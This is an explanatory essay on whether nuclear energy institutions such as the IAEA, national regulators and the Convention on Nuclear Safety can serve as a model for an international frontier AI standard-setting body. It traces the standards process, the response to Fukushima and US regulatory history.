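# Nuclear energy institutions as a model for an AI standard-setting body

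## Why is nuclear energy used as a model for governing AI?

A serious nuclear reactor accident can spread radioactive material across borders, and the uranium and plutonium handled in civil plants can be processed further for use in bombs. Governments have therefore set up several layers of control over the industry. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body based in Vienna and founded in 1957. More than 170 countries work with it, according to Quartz. It promotes the safe and peaceful use of nuclear energy and helps hold its members to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most of the world's states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

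Since 2023, company executives, diplomats and heads of government have proposed institutions for artificial intelligence (AI) similar to those for nuclear energy. They usually mean frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of developers make these models, and nearly all are private companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Making a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. People often measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that a chip performs.

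Some researchers instead define frontier AI by its danger. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, uses the term for highly capable models whose abilities could pose a severe risk to public safety. Under this definition, a model that is dangerous in 2026 will still count as frontier AI in 2028, when it is far behind the most advanced models.

Aviation and medicine also have strict safety regimes, but people choose nuclear technology as a model mostly because of the size of the possible harm. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, finds that authors also point to the dual use of both technologies (for good and for harm), their origins in scientific breakthroughs and their strategic value. Other people are drawn to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, call the IAEA and the treaty system around it one of the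 most successful cases of international governance of a new technology. They credit its combination of technical skill, legitimacy and independence, and recall that in 2003 its head contradicted the United States before the UN Security Council over weapons in Iraq. But a similar danger does not by itself call for a similar remedy, and the IAEA may owe its success to conditions that AI lacks.

### Five jobs in one phrase

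"An IAEA for AI" can mean at least five things, because governing a dangerous technology involves at least five jobs, and in the nuclear field different institutions do them.

A safety standard is a written statement of what a safe design or practice must achieve. It is binding only if a law, contract or treaty makes it so. An operator is the organisation that runs a nuclear plant and is responsible for its safety; the nearest AI counterpart is the developer. A regulator is a public authority that can license, inspect, fine or stop an operator.

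| Job | What it involves | Who does it in nuclear energy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing standards | Stating what a safe design or practice must achieve | The IAEA publishes international safety standards; national authorities write binding rules |
| Licensing | Giving or refusing permission to build and run a plant | National regulators, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Verifying | Checking from outside that someone is keeping a rule | National regulators inspect plants for safety; IAEA inspectors check that nuclear material has not gone to weapons |
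| Operating | Running the plant and answering for its safety | Private companies and state operators, such as France's EDF and Russia's Rosatom |
| Promoting | Helping people to use the technology | The IAEA, through training and technical help; governments and reactor makers |

Operators also send experts to look over one another's plants. This peer review is a softer kind of checking, usually without legal penalties.

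The IAEA has a part in three of the five jobs, but it does not license reactors or run power stations. Its inspectors work under a system called safeguards and look for missing nuclear material, not faulty equipment. An AI body that closely copied the IAEA could publish standards, inspect for one narrow purpose and help countries use the technology, but it could not stop a company from releasing a model. Many people who ask for an IAEA for AI seem to want it to have that power, which in nuclear energy belongs to national regulators.

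Discussions of the IAEA as a model for AI governance tend to overlook its promotion of nuclear technology, which is very different from its role as a watchdog and makes up a good deal of its work. Backovsky and Bryson list medicine, agriculture and law enforcement among the uses of nuclear technology that the IAEA deals with, and they stress the technical coordination it provides to states and their industries. In RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), Karryl Kim Sagun-Trajano, a research fellow at a Singapore school of international studies, describes how the agency builds countries' ability to run nuclear technology safely by training people, developing staff, and managing and sharing knowledge. She suggests that an AI agency could do the same to narrow the gap between countries that lead in AI and countries that lag.

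### From a company's post to the Security Council

Backovsky and Bryson date the public debate at least to 6 April 2023, when *Wired* magazine published a call for global oversight of AI by Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on AI ethics. The best-known version came on 22 May in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than even human-level AI, and thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. They argued that the world could not simply wait and react to a risk of that size, and gave nuclear energy as the common historical example.

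Their plan would place any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of a resource such as compute, under an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. It could also restrict how widely a developer deployed a system and set the level of security around it. They hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this workable. Companies would start by voluntarily adopting some of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries could then put the rules into effect. Models well below the threshold would not need licences or audits. Each country would still decide questions such as what an AI may say.

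The proposed agency would do much more than the IAEA. Its inspections and tests would be a form of verification, its limits on deployment would amount to licensing, and someone would have to write the standards used in the tests. The post also raises the possibility of a joint project that major governments would set up and many existing AI efforts would join, which would make governments operators. The agency it describes resembles a national nuclear regulator with worldwide reach, which does not exist for reactors.

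On 12 June 2023, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported the idea of an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inquirer Business' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) reported that he was backing a proposal by AI executives, but his own words were more tentative than the headline. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he was giving a press briefing about disinformation on digital platforms and discussed the agency only when a reporter asked about AI. He said he would favour an agency "inspired by" the IAEA, but that only member states could create it. He liked the IAEA because it was solid and knowledge-based and had some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He doubted that fixed rules could work for a technology that moves so quickly, and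 preferred codes of conduct and other non-binding norms that the parties would keep revising. He also remarked that AI's developers were the first to call for regulation, though it was not clear exactly what some of them meant by it.

By July, Guterres had widened the model beyond the IAEA. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for AI ‘that bridges divides’, rather than pushing us apart* (2023) quotes him naming three inspirations for a new UN body: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The climate panel assesses research but, unlike the IAEA, does not carry out inspections. The body he now described would gather expertise for the world's governments and could support joint work on AI for sustainable development. Within two months of OpenAI's post, the IAEA comparison had been used to support both an agency that could restrict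 deployment and one that would mainly advise.

People were still loosely comparing AI governance to nuclear governance in 2026. On 16 September, the news agency AFP reported that Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed Guterres, wanted governments to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Tonga had nominated A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat, according to Lrytas' Lithuanian version of the story, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). She also said that the United States and China had to agree on the technology's future, but she didn't describe an agency, standards or inspections. Her remarks show how widely the comparison has spread, but they are not a version of OpenAI's proposal.

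Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, was another nominee for UN Secretary-General, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series*. In July 2026 RIA Novosti published an interview with him as *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), a headline that describes him as opposing global control over AI. His own words were a little milder. He said he was "not a big supporter" of what some people call AI governance, because he thought it nearly impossible to take in what was happening in Russia, China and the United States and pretend to manage it all. He preferred some common criteria, and he wanted to work with the leading companies, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, to get certain minimum guarantees. His approach still follows the nuclear model in part, because it keeps common standards but without a global authority.

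Governments came closest to a concrete request on 22 September, when the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission said they wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). They also wanted shared reporting of incidents, and the possible body would have UN backing and set safety standards (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). But US President Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy called an AI counterpart of the IAEA unlikely, because the spread of the technology is hard to control (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026).

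Guterres himself had shifted his focus from the agency to its tasks. In late November he asked for a framework for managing AI risk within a year. He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He told the Security Council on 24 November that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because their makers had to answer for them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). However, it is mostly national regulators and courts that hold makers to account, and the IAEA has little to do with it.

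### What researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She searched two large academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, using terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation" alongside "artificial intelligence". She then read titles, abstracts and introductions, and checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She included works if AI risk or governance was their main subject and they drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, those that made no recommendations for AI, and those whose only proposal was that existing treaties should cover particular uses of AI.

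Those rules are sensible for collecting lessons, but they favour authors who thought there were lessons to collect. The 43 works show how people use the comparison, but their number is not evidence that it is sound.

Hatz sorts them into four problem areas:

1. **The early development of a transformative technology.** These works look at the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control. Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will buy them time later.
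2. **International security and strategy.** Here authors borrow from theories of deterrence and arms races. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues turned mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on its AI infrastructure deters a state from seeking dominance through superintelligence.
3. **International institutions and agreements.** This is where the IAEA appears most, and most of the analyses that discuss it also stress its limits as a model.
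4. **Domestic safety regulation.** A newer group of works looks at national regulators of nuclear power and aviation, at liability for nuclear accidents, and at the reporting of accidents and near misses. Hatz calls this group quite optimistic.

Researchers view the national regulator most favorably, while the political slogan is about the IAEA. This difference matters for anyone designing a standard-setting body.

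Critics of the comparison point to four main differences: AI software is intangible, companies lead its development, progress is fast, and governments disagree about the risk. Hatz answers that several uses of the analogy do not depend on the two fields being closely alike, and she describes three.

Theories of deterrence and stability from nuclear history help analysts describe rivalry over AI and identify exactly where it differs from the nuclear case. One model in her review combines the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race. In this model, investment in safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

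The nuclear case also offers warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, and one of the studies attributes this to a belief that the plan would cement American dominance. Hatz concludes that a proposal for AI should not lock in one country's lead. Differences between the fields can also serve as warnings, because they can show that a policy which worked for uranium would fail for software.

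The nuclear analogy also widens the range of ideas that people are willing to discuss. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, so advocates of an international monopoly over compute can cite a respectable earlier proposal.

Hatz is right that none of this requires close similarity between nuclear energy and AI, but it isn't enough to justify copying an institution. The Baruch Plan failed, and an idea isn't workable just because eminent people once took it seriously. Borrowing a mechanism such as licensing or inspection requires knowing why it works for reactors and whether the same conditions hold for AI. The critics' four differences matter for that question, though their importance may vary widely between mechanisms.

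It also matters whether the model is nuclear weapons or nuclear energy, because their governance has nearly opposite aims. A-Baki spoke of weapons and Guterres, in November, of energy. The treaty system tries to keep the number of states with nuclear weapons small, while states accept that others will build reactors and try to see that they run them safely. Companies already sell frontier AI to the public, so civil nuclear energy is the closer comparison for a body that sets safety standards. Civil nuclear energy still involves some weapons control, since material from a civil plant can end up in a bomb, and IAEA inspectors account for that material to prevent this.

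## How are nuclear safety standards made, and whom do they bind?

Article III.A.6 of the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute of 1956, authorizes the agency to "establish or adopt" safety standards "for protection of health and minimization of danger to life and property". The agency must consult the UN bodies concerned, and the standards can cover working conditions. Tonhauser (2009), then head of the IAEA's nuclear and treaty law section, also pointed to two broader clauses, on encouraging the peaceful use of atomic energy and on exchanging technical information.

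Article III.A.6 also determines whom the standards bind. They apply automatically to the IAEA's own operations and to any operation that uses materials, equipment, facilities, services or information that the agency has provided or arranged. They apply to other operations only if a state requests it. A country that buys a reactor directly from a foreign company has no duty under the Statute to follow the standards. In the foreword to a standard from the IAEA (2006), Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the agency, wrote that the agency must use the standards in its own operations, while a state "can" apply them through its regulations. The IAEA calls regulating safety "a national responsibility" on its *Safety standards* page.

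The IAEA has much more power over projects that it assists. Before approving one, its Board of Governors (35 member states) must consider whether the proposed health and safety standards are adequate. The agency can then examine the reactor's design, prescribe safety measures and send inspectors with access at all times to the relevant places, data and people. If a state breaks the conditions, the Board reports this to the UN Security Council and can suspend the assistance and ask for the materials back.

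The founders expected the agency to become a major supplier of nuclear material. Most countries bought their fuel and reactors from one another instead, so these powers cover few power stations. An AI agency would have the same problem if its authority depended on supplying something, such as compute, that developers could get elsewhere.

### "Shall" and "should"

The IAEA publishes its safety standards in three tiers. The Safety Fundamentals, a short text from 2006, contain one overall objective and ten principles. The Safety Requirements use "shall" to set the conditions that a plant, an operator or a government has to meet. The Safety Guides use "should" to recommend ways of meeting them.

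All three tiers address the loss of electricity, for example. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, and most plants need electricity to pump cooling water. Principle 8 of the Fundamentals requires practical measures to prevent accidents and limit their effects. Requirement 68 in the IAEA's *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, a set of 82 requirements for reactor design, is more specific: the design "shall include an emergency power supply" for times when the outside grid fails, and an alternate source for more serious situations. The Guide on this subject, the IAEA's *SSG-34 Design of Electrical Power Systems for Nuclear Power Plants*, recommends what features the power systems should have and how engineers should develop them.

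In an IAEA safety standard, "shall" only marks what a plant needs in order to conform to the standard, and the IAEA cannot fine anyone for ignoring it. "Should" is weaker, because operators may meet a requirement in a different way from the one in the Guide, as the IAEA (2025) confirmed in its long-term plan for the standards. The preamble to the standards requires the alternative to be equivalent.

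Even the requirements contain few figures. Under Requirement 68, the alternate power source must be independent of the emergency supply, physically separate from it, and able to provide enough power to prevent significant damage to the reactor core and the spent fuel. Designers and national regulators work out how many generators this takes and how long they must run. This helps the same text suit many countries and kinds of reactor, but it also means that two countries can both follow it and have quite different plants.

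Under the long-term plan, the IAEA also wants a new topic to have reached "a certain level of maturity" before it starts a Guide. Until then, it prefers to publish less formal reports. Many of the methods developers now use to test frontier models are so new that they would probably belong in a report rather than a Guide.

### Fourteen steps

Each new standard or revision begins with an IAEA employee, the technical officer, who follows the 14 steps of the IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020). Standing committees of national experts, many from regulators, do most of the reviewing, with separate committees for nuclear safety, radiation, transport, waste, emergencies and security. The Commission on Safety Standards, a group of senior national officials, oversees the whole set.

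| Steps | What happens | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The technical officer writes a proposal and an internal committee checks it | 1.5 months |
| 3 | The expert committees review the proposal | 3 months |
| 4 | The Commission on Safety Standards approves the proposal | 2.5 months |
| 5 | The officer and outside experts write the draft | 2–12 months |
| 6–7 | IAEA staff and then the expert committees review the draft | 4 months |
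| 8–9 | Member states comment and the officer responds | 6–8 months |
| 10–11 | Staff and committees review the revised draft | 4 months |
| 12 | Editors prepare the text and the Commission endorses it | 4 months |
| 13 | The Board of Governors approves it | 3.5 months |
| 14 | The IAEA publishes it | 1 month |

These minimum times add up to between 32 and 44 months. Seven months pass before anyone starts on the draft, because the committees and the Commission first decide whether the document is needed. Guides do not go to the Board, which saves three and a half months.

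Member states normally have 120 days to comment on a draft standard. The IAEA expects each government to consult interested domestic parties and send one combined response, so a company that runs or builds reactors influences the text largely through its government. Observer organisations may also comment, but the technical officer must give precedence to a member state if the two disagree. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, write many of their own safety rules.

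The officer then lists every comment with a reply. In August 2013 the IAEA (2013) compiled such a table for a draft Guide on electrical power. Finland suggested a new chapter on plant layout, which affects where the cables run, and Ukraine wanted a requirement on the strength of the outside grid. The agency rejected both as outside the Guide's scope. Sweden complained that paragraph 5.13 came straight after 5.6, and the agency corrected the numbering. Canada pointed out that the design requirements underlying the Guide were about to change.

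No country has a veto in this process. The committees try to reach consensus, and under the Statute the Board decides most questions by a majority of the members present and voting. The IAEA publishes a list of current drafts that shows the step each has reached.

A full revision can take much longer than the minimum. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2026) sets out a plan to rewrite the reactor-design requirements. The current requirements are mainly for water-cooled reactors on land, but member states are considering reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt, as well as small modular plants and plants that can be moved. The agency approved the proposal internally in July 2025 and plans to publish the new requirements in the second quarter of 2031, when the present edition will be 15 years old. Member states will first see a draft for formal comment in early 2029.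 The agency expects to need about 400 weeks of experts' time, which covers ten week-long meetings of up to 20 people and about a week of work per person between meetings. It expects its own staff to spend another 110 weeks.

The Commission wants a quicker process. In the 2025 plan, it called for one that can keep up with new science and technology, with the time for each standard based on how new, complex and important for safety the topic is. But it also wants the standards to remain stable, because countries copy parts of them into their own regulations.

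AI developers release new frontier models every few months, so a detailed AI standard would be out of date long before it completed these 14 steps. Cutting paperwork would help only a little, because much of the time goes into giving governments several chances to object. Those chances are why governments can later accept the result as an international consensus. A faster AI body would have to settle for less agreement or write mostly about principles that stay the same from one model to the next.

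### How advice becomes law

National regulators are the main users of the standards, and in the preamble the IAEA invites states to use them as a reference for their own rules. Some countries follow them closely. In a note on a draft regulation, China's National Nuclear Safety Administration says it modelled its 2004 rules for operating nuclear plants on an IAEA text from 2000. It then revised them with reference to the IAEA's 2016 edition.

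A regulator can also write a requirement into a plant's licence. The operator must then meet it or risk losing permission to run the plant, even if parliament has never voted on the requirement.

The European Union adopted a directive on nuclear safety in 2009, drawing on the IAEA's principles, and strengthened it in July 2014. Under the 2014 version, designers of new plants must aim to prevent accidents and, if one happens anyway, to avoid early or large releases of radioactive material. The IAEA's design requirements similarly call for designers to "practically eliminate" chains of events that lead to such releases. But EU member countries must put directives into national law, and the European Commission can take a government to court for failing to do so.

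Contracts can also make safety standards binding. When the IAEA assists a project, it writes the safety conditions into its agreement with the state. A country that buys a reactor can put the IAEA's standards into the contract, which requires the seller to deliver a design that meets them. Companies hoping to sell the same reactor in many countries have a commercial reason to follow standards that all their customers' regulators know.

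In all these cases, the IAEA's text is binding only because someone who already has legal power over the plant, or a contract with its builder, decides to use it. An AI standard-setting body could work the same way, but only where a regulator, a court or a major customer was ready to adopt its standards.

The standards are weaker for older plants. The IAEA accepts in the preamble to its standards that facilities built in an earlier period may not fully meet the current requirements, and it leaves each state to decide what to do about them. In the design requirements, it asks only for a comparison with the current standards, to see whether there are reasonably practicable ways to make an old plant safer.

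### From Fukushima to a Chinese regulation

The rules on backup power show how long the whole process can take. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. A tsunami 14 to 15 metres high then flooded the plant's main and backup power systems. Five of the six reactors lost power for a long time, and three of those had severe accidents.

*Status and Perspective of China's Nuclear Safety Philosophy and Requirements*, by Yang, Li and Chai, describes what China did next. Yang and Chai work at the Chinese environment ministry's nuclear safety centre, and their account is favourable. Chinese officials inspected the country's nuclear plants between March and December 2011 and found them broadly sound, but some had weaknesses. At Qinshan, the sea wall was 9.70 metres high, lower than the 10.01-metre flood that the plant was supposed to withstand. The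 wall is now 12.7 metres high.

In 2012 China's National Nuclear Safety Administration issued technical requirements for improving existing plants after the Fukushima accident. A site with several reactors had to have at least two sets of portable pumping equipment and at least two portable power supplies, one of which had to be able to run a pump that feeds water to the reactor or its steam generators. The regulator called the requirements a trial version because it expected to learn more about the accident.

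The IAEA was slower: it began to review its requirements in 2011, but its *Safety of nuclear power plants* (2012) did not include the lessons of Fukushima. The Board of Governors approved a revised text in March 2015, and *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016) replaced the earlier edition. The agency added paragraphs under Requirement 68, with numbers such as 6.44A and 6.45A to preserve the old numbering. They contain the rules on a separate alternate power source and require designs that let workers safely connect portable equipment to restore power.

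China then rewrote its own design code. Its regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, used the IAEA's new edition as a reference and combined it with requirements it had been drafting itself. The resulting *Safety regulation for design of nuclear power plant* (2016) came into force on 26 October 2016, the day it was issued, and replaced a code from 2004. It includes requirements on portable equipment and binds anyone who designs a nuclear power plant in China. By the time of Yang and colleagues' article, the regulator had also finished a guide on electrical power systems, the same subject as the IAEA's Guide.

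The binding rule came more than five and a half years after the accident, but only a few months after the IAEA published its text. National regulators, not the IAEA, started the change. China had asked for portable equipment four years earlier, and the US regulator ordered similar measures in March 2012. The IAEA combined what national regulators had learned, and China then used the common text for its permanent code.

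China would probably have kept its rules on portable equipment without the IAEA. The agency more clearly influenced the concepts behind the new code, such as the "practical elimination" of large releases, which China adopted from the IAEA as a safety goal. The IAEA has no figure for how much portable equipment a site needs, and Yang and colleagues reported that Chinese experts were still debating the amount for sites with four to six reactors. An international AI body would have much less national experience to draw on if governments set it up before they had strong AI regulators of their own.

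### A treaty without penalties

Governments have also turned some general safety principles into treaty law in the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994 and in force since 1996. The convention covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Its objectives are a high level of nuclear safety worldwide, effective defences against radiation from nuclear installations, and the prevention of accidents.

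Each state that joins must have national safety rules, a licensing system, and a regulator that can inspect plants and enforce the rules. The state must keep the regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy and ensure that the licence holder has prime responsibility for safety. If an existing plant falls short, the state must ensure that all reasonably practicable improvements happen urgently. If these are not enough, the state should plan to shut the plant down, though it may consider its energy needs and the economic effects when choosing the date.

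The states that have joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety check one another's compliance. About every three years, each one reports on how it has met its duties, and the others read the report and send questions. They then discuss the reports at a review meeting in Vienna. China's *Seventh National Report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2016), for example, covers 2013 to 2015.

The Convention has no inspectors and imposes no fines. If two states disagree about what it means, it only requires them to consult each other. The negotiators relied on states' common interest in safety and their wish to look competent in front of their peers. Discussions at the meetings are confidential, which may make officials more honest about their problems but also makes it hard for outsiders to know whether the meetings change much.

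After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment to make the Convention stricter. States would have to design and build new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid long-term contamination outside the plant. The same objectives would guide improvements to existing plants. In 2014 the members voted to hold a diplomatic conference on the proposal. The United States was among the opponents, who worried about the cost of changing old reactors. They also worried that members would end up under different rules, since an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification could take many years.

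The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 and could not agree on the amendment, so the states unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The declaration sets much the same objective for new plants as the amendment did. It also calls for regular safety assessments of existing plants, with timely improvements where these are reasonably practicable, and says that states should take the IAEA's standards into account in their national rules. The declaration is a political promise with no legal force, but the members agreed to report on it at their review meetings, so a government that ignores it can expect questions from other members.

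The EU had put a very similar objective into binding law seven months earlier. Unlike the Convention's members, EU members already had a common court and a long habit of making law together. The Convention's members could agree on what a safe plant should achieve, but they would not accept a new legal duty to achieve it. An AI treaty would probably face the same difficulty.

Rules that cover only new systems may work better for AI than for nuclear energy. Reactors run for decades, so a rule for new reactors leaves most plants unchanged for a long time. Developers replace AI models much sooner, so a rule for new models would soon cover most of those in use. Models that anyone can download are an exception, because developers cannot withdraw them.

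### Review missions

The IAEA also sends teams of experts to review safety, but only when a country invites them. Its Integrated Regulatory Review Service examines national regulators, and its Operational Safety Review Teams, which began work in the 1980s, examine plants. Most of the experts come from regulators or operators in other countries. They compare what they find with the IAEA's standards and make recommendations, and a team usually returns some years later to see how the host has responded. A mission report can measure a country's regulator against the standards even if the country ignored them when writing its laws.

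China received four such reviews of its regulation, in 2000, 2004, 2010 and 2016, according to Yang and colleagues, who stress how positive the IAEA was. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to China* (2016) covers the last one, which ran from 28 August to 8 September 2016. China issued its new design code seven weeks after that review ended, but it had started drafting new design requirements years before, so the timing alone doesn't show that the review prompted the code.

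The same difficulty affects most of the evidence that missions change practice. Follow-up teams record which earlier recommendations the host country has carried out, but host countries chose to be reviewed and may have been planning the changes anyway. The IAEA is also judging the success of its own advice. A better test would compare similar regulators with and without a mission, and would measure how well they perform, not only how many recommendations they carry out.

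Hosting a peer review mission does not always fix a regulator's weaknesses. Japan's regulator hosted one in 2007, but its oversight still had serious weaknesses when the tsunami struck four years later. For EU countries, inviting reviewers is no longer entirely voluntary. The 2009 directive requires each country to arrange an international peer review of its regulator and national framework at least once every ten years.

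## What happens when the state owns the nuclear operator?

Many governments own the nuclear plants that their own regulators inspect. Others, including the United States, which has the most reactors, leave nuclear power to private companies. The six countries below have most of the world's reactors. The counts are approximate because plants open, close and restart every year.

| Country | Reactors | Who owns the operators | Who regulates them |
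|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 95 | Mostly private companies; the federal Tennessee Valley Authority owns seven reactors | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
| China | About 60 | State companies, chiefly CNNC and CGN | National Nuclear Safety Administration, part of the environment ministry |
| France | 57 | EDF, wholly state-owned since 2023 | ASNR, an independent authority |
| Russia | About 35 | Rosatom, a state corporation | Rostekhnadzor, a federal agency under the government |
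| Japan | 33, of which about half have restarted since 2011 | Mostly private regional companies; the state has controlled TEPCO since 2012 | Nuclear Regulation Authority |
| South Korea | About 26 | KHNP, part of the mainly state-owned power company KEPCO | Nuclear Safety and Security Commission |

Britain fits neither pattern. Most of its working reactors belong to EDF, so a British regulator inspects plants that the French state controls.

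Rosatom has a much wider role than the other operators. It runs Russia's nuclear power plants and nuclear weapons complex, makes nuclear fuel and builds reactors abroad. Russia's president appoints its head, and the 2007 law that created Rosatom also lets it write some of the industry's rules.

### What a government gains and risks

The clearest advantage of state ownership is financing. A reactor can take ten years to build and decades to earn back its cost, and few private investors will wait that long. Russia agreed to lend Egypt up to 25 billion dollars for four reactors that Rosatom is building at El Dabaa. France bought out EDF's remaining private shareholders after the company lost almost 18 billion euros in 2022, when corrosion problems helped to shut down many of its reactors.

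A government can also tell a company it owns what to do. In February 2022 President Emmanuel Macron announced that EDF would build six new reactors. No American president could do that for a private power company. A government could use the same power to order a safety improvement, or to keep an ageing plant running through a cold winter.

South Korea's state nuclear operator hid a serious failure, even though ownership should give a government better information by letting it appoint directors and ask for any document. On 9 February 2012, a reactor at the Kori plant lost all power for 12 minutes during maintenance because an emergency generator did not start. Managers concealed this from the regulator for about a month. The next year, the regulator shut down reactors after learning that someone had forged test certificates for their safety cables.

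The main danger is that the government ends up checking itself. If a regulator closes a state-owned plant, the government loses income and may have to explain a power shortage. Ministers may appoint the regulator's head and set the regulator's budget. They can keep embarrassing facts secret, which is easier in an industry with military links. Ministers who have promised voters a nuclear future will not welcome a regulator who casts doubt on it. However, a government can put promotion ahead of safety even when it doesn't own the plants, as happened in the early years of American nuclear power.

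### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States began with a state monopoly on nuclear energy. A 1946 law barred private companies from using it commercially, and the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the whole field, mainly to make weapons. In 1954 Congress let companies build power plants and told the AEC both to promote the new industry and to protect the public from its dangers. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that the AEC's functions "proved to be incompatible" within one agency. They wrote as historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which exists because these functions were separated, but they also credit the AEC with careful rules and cautious engineering.

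The AEC was in a hurry because Britain and the Soviet Union were also developing nuclear power. In 1953 Thomas Murray, one of the commissioners, spoke of a "nuclear power race". American power companies hesitated because reactors would cost more than plants burning fossil fuels. The AEC offered to help them with research and to waive charges for the use of government-owned fuel for seven years. It also tried not to burden them with rules. Willard Libby, another commissioner, said in 1955 that the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation would kill the new technology at birth.

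In January 1956 a group of power companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a complex type designed to make more fuel than it uses. The site was on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The AEC was still considering the application when its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony.

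The commissioners granted a conditional permit on 2 August by three votes to one, six days before the planned ceremony. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that they would not ordinarily grant a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program". The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. The reactor opened in the 1960s. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, but no one was injured.

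In 1957, Congress responded to the Detroit case by making the advisory committee permanent by law. It also required that the committee's reports on licence applications be made public and that every reactor have a public hearing. Congressional staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. A new AI regulator could easily have the same difficulty, since much of the expertise is inside AI companies.

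A worse episode began in late 1970, when researchers in Idaho tested a small model of an emergency cooling system. The system floods the reactor core with water if a pipe breaks and the normal coolant escapes. The researchers heated a simulated core nine inches long (a power reactor's core was 144 inches), let the coolant out through a break and injected the emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the water, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break without reaching the core.

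The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not show that real systems would fail. But nobody had expected the result, and the AEC had been diverting money from this kind of research to its breeder programme. Walker and Wellock say the AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, while power companies wanted faster licensing. In June 1971 the AEC published temporary rules for cooling systems before its own task force had finished studying them.

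When the news came out, the AEC held hearings, which took 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, testified that he was surprised to find people in the government's own laboratories whose views were so close to his, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019).

Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, but the nuclear industry also complained about it. After the 1973 oil crisis, President Richard Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that would concentrate on licensing plants, presumably to speed up the process. President Gerald Ford signed the law that split the AEC on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the opening of its two successors to 19 January 1975. The NRC took over regulation, while research and development went to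 an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

The split did not make the regulator good at its job. In 1979 about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but neither the NRC nor the industry had compiled and shared the information. The accident led the industry to set up its own peer review system.

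### Chernobyl

In the Soviet Union, the state designed, owned, ran and regulated its nuclear reactors. On 26 April 1986, the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. The operators had turned off safety systems and then lost control of the reactor, and the plant had no containment building to hold back the radioactive material. But many of the causes originated outside the control room.

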